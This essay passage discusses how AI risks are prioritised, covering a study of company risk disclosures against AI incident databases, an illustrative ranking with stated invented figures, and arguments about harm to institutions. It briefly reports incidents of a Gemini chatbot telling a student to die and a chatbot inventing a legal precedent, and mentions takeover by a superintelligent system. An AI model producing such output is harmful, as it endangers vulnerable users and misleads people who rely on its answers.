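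There is a fair argument for short lists of risks. If a company promises not to release a model that gives real help with biological weapons, outsiders have some chance of checking whether it kept the promise. A promise not to harm democracy would be nearly impossible to check, and the company would be judging the political effects of its own product.

### Which harms companies disclose to investors

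American law requires listed companies to disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these disclosures match the harms AI has caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the 24 risk types that the Delphi experts rated.

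For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. An incident counted as disclosed if the next filing mentioned that type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself. By this lenient standard, companies disclosed half of the incidents overall, including 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of "social system harms", which affect the flow of information, the democratic process or the distribution of power.

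Those social harms included all 65 incidents of damage to the information ecosystem, none of which companies disclosed, and 64 incidents of disinformation or surveillance, two of which they disclosed. Companies disclosed incidents of false information much more often, because these count as system failures. Two Google incidents in November 2024 show the difference. Its Gemini chatbot generated a message telling a student to die, and changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second.

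Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the gap could be due to chance. Companies that list more risks will match more incidents, whatever the incidents are, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. If the matches were accidental, companies would have disclosed the risks behind about 29% of social system harms before they happened. The actual figure was 1%. The gap also appeared within single companies. Microsoft had previously disclosed the risk behind 60% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

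The gap in disclosure between system failures and social system harms is not closing. The share of system failures that companies did not disclose dropped from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, while the share for social system harms was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

Companies most likely omit these harms because nobody makes them pay for them. A person whose data leaks can complain or sue, but a voter has no claim against anyone when the quality of their country's news declines. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures rather than costs, so they can't rule out that some of these harms were expensive and companies left them out anyway. They don't treat the omissions as violations of the law.

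The results apply only loosely to AI misuse. The social system harms include the effects of ordinary products, such as changes to a search engine. OpenAI isn't in the sample because it doesn't file with the American regulator, yet it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A disclosure can also match an incident without mentioning who it harmed. For example, a company's warning that its chatbot may give inaccurate answers would match an incident in which the chatbot invented a legal precedent, even if the filing never mentions courts.

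Filings still influence priorities because managers are more likely to monitor a risk that their company reports to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to require companies to report their effects on the public as well as on investors. The other is to fine companies for harming the public, which would make the harm matter to investors too. Fines would work only if authorities could establish how much harm a company had done, so the measurement problem would remain.

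### How one missing number changes a ranking

Suppose a government agency has to rank three risks (the figures are invented). The first is an AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals, with a 10% chance each year of causing $400 million of damage. The second is fraud with cloned voices, which costs $25 million a year. The third is fake material, sent to courts and public consultations every year, which does damage that nobody has measured.

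| Method | Hospital cyberattack | Voice fraud | Fake material | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count unmeasured harm as zero | $40 million | $25 million | $0 | Cyberattack, fraud, fakes |
| Multiply severity level by likelihood grade | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Fraud, fakes, cyberattack |
| Estimate a range | $40 million | $25 million | $10 million to $160 million | Fakes could be first, second or third |

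In the first row, the agency multiplies each loss by its probability and leaves out what it can't measure, so fake material comes last however much damage it does. Leaving the damage out has the same effect as counting it as zero, though few officials would say that it is zero.

In the second row, the agency gives each risk a severity level from the MIT scale and a likelihood grade from 1 to 5, then multiplies them, as many organisations do. Fake material gets level 2, the same as election interference, and now comes second. The cyberattack drops to last because a $400 million loss is 16 times as large as a $25 million one but only one level higher. Another rater might decide that the fakes were undermining democratic institutions and give them level 3, which would tie them with fraud for first place. The order therefore depends on one word in a rubric and on treating the levels as quantities.

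In the third row, the agency asks what the fakes cost people through wrong decisions, repeated consultations and hours of checking. Its reviewers settle on a range of $10 million to $160 million a year, which spans four doublings (10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 160). If each doubling is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the fakes do more damage than the cyberattack, a 17% chance that they fall between the cyberattack and the fraud, and a 33% chance that they do the least damage of the three.

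A range may not give the agency a definite ranking, but it shows how uncertain the estimate is and can be enough for a decision. Suppose a given budget could cut the expected damage from cyberattacks by 10% or from fraud by 10%, saving $4 million or $2.5 million. The same money could instead buy software that checks citations and contacts the supposed senders of comments. If that halved the expected damage from fakes, it would save between $5 million and $80 million, so it would be the best choice even at the bottom of the range. If it cut the damage by only 5%, it would save between $0.5 million and $8 million, and the agency would need a better estimate before choosing.

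In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked how bad each risk was, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. That is one reason not to treat the ratings as a spending plan.

### The case for giving institutions priority

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey write that a complex society cooperates and adapts through courts, universities and the press. If they are right, harm to institutions makes other harms worse. A ministry that believes 10,000 fake comments might drop a rule on hospital security, and the next cyberattack would then do more damage. One Delphi expert similarly argued that markets, democracies and international law could not function without shared facts.

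The argument is plausible, but its force depends on how much weaker institutions would worsen the other two risks in the example. Making them 10% worse would add $6.5 million a year to the damage, too little to change the order in the first row, while making them twice as bad would add $65 million and put harm to institutions first. Hartzog and Silbey give reasons to expect a large effect but no way to estimate it.

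In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an AI catastrophe could be accumulative as well as decisive. Most discussion concerns what she calls decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and loss of trust would each weaken society and reinforce one another, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived caused a collapse.

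If the danger lies in how risks combine, it is a mistake to rate them one at a time, as the Delphi study did. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. An expert could reasonably give low ratings to disinformation and to power centralisation while believing that the two together were very dangerous, and the survey would not have recorded that belief.

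Critics can answer that almost any nuisance could contribute to a collapse at some unspecified time, so the theory doesn't help anyone decide which ones to prioritize. The best reply is that a loss of resilience would be observable, because institutions would take longer to recover from similar shocks. For example, a court service could record how long its backlog takes to return to normal after each surge of fabricated filings. If recovery times stayed the same for years, Kasirzadeh's account would look less convincing for courts.

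### The case against

The most practical objection is that a vague harm can be used to justify a budget of any size. An agency that prevents hospital cyberattacks can stop spending when attacks become rare, but an agency that protects trust in democracy will always find some distrust left to address. It can also present a fall in trust as proof that it needs more money and a rise as proof that the money worked. Supporters can meet this objection by funding only goals that could fail, such as keeping the share of filings with invented citations below 0.15%. That excludes much of what people mean by harm to institutions, including cynicism, but the tradeoff is probably worthwhile.

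Censorship is a more serious worry. A government that treats false information as a threat comparable to weapons can use that as an excuse to suppress its critics, and the damage to institutions could easily exceed anything AI has done. The Delphi category of disinformation includes AI used for censorship and propaganda. The best response is to protect procedures instead of policing opinions. A ministry can ask whether the person named on a comment sent it, and a court can check that a cited precedent exists, without judging anyone's views. Elections are harder to protect this way because campaign falsehoods reach voters as political speech, but election officials can still verify their own announcements and publish results that others can audit.

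The strongest objection is that moving money to work on diffuse harms could lead to preventable deaths. If a hospital security programme saves one life for every $2 million, moving $20 million from it to a campaign for public trust would lead to ten more deaths. The people who would die are as hard to identify in advance as the people who suffer from a weakened court, but there is much better evidence that the programme saves them. The evidence for large effects on trust is weak, since most experiments have found small ones. One Delphi expert suspected that extra misinformation can do only limited harm, because people know little about politics and already believe falsehoods from mainstream sources.

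Supporters reply that bad decisions kill people too. If fabricated evidence submitted to a consultation leads a regulator to approve a dangerous product, the deaths will appear in the accident statistics and nobody will connect them to the consultation. That can happen, but anyone who uses the argument to take money from hospitals should be able to show how such evidence led to deaths in at least some real cases.

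A better reply is that reducing harm to institutions seldom means neglecting the risk from weapons. Looking up citations and writing to a sample of commenters cost very little compared with hospital security, and courts and ministries can pay for them from their own budgets. Critics who refuse to rank harm to institutions above weapons could still accept this, because a cheap and effective precaution is worth taking wherever the risk ranks.
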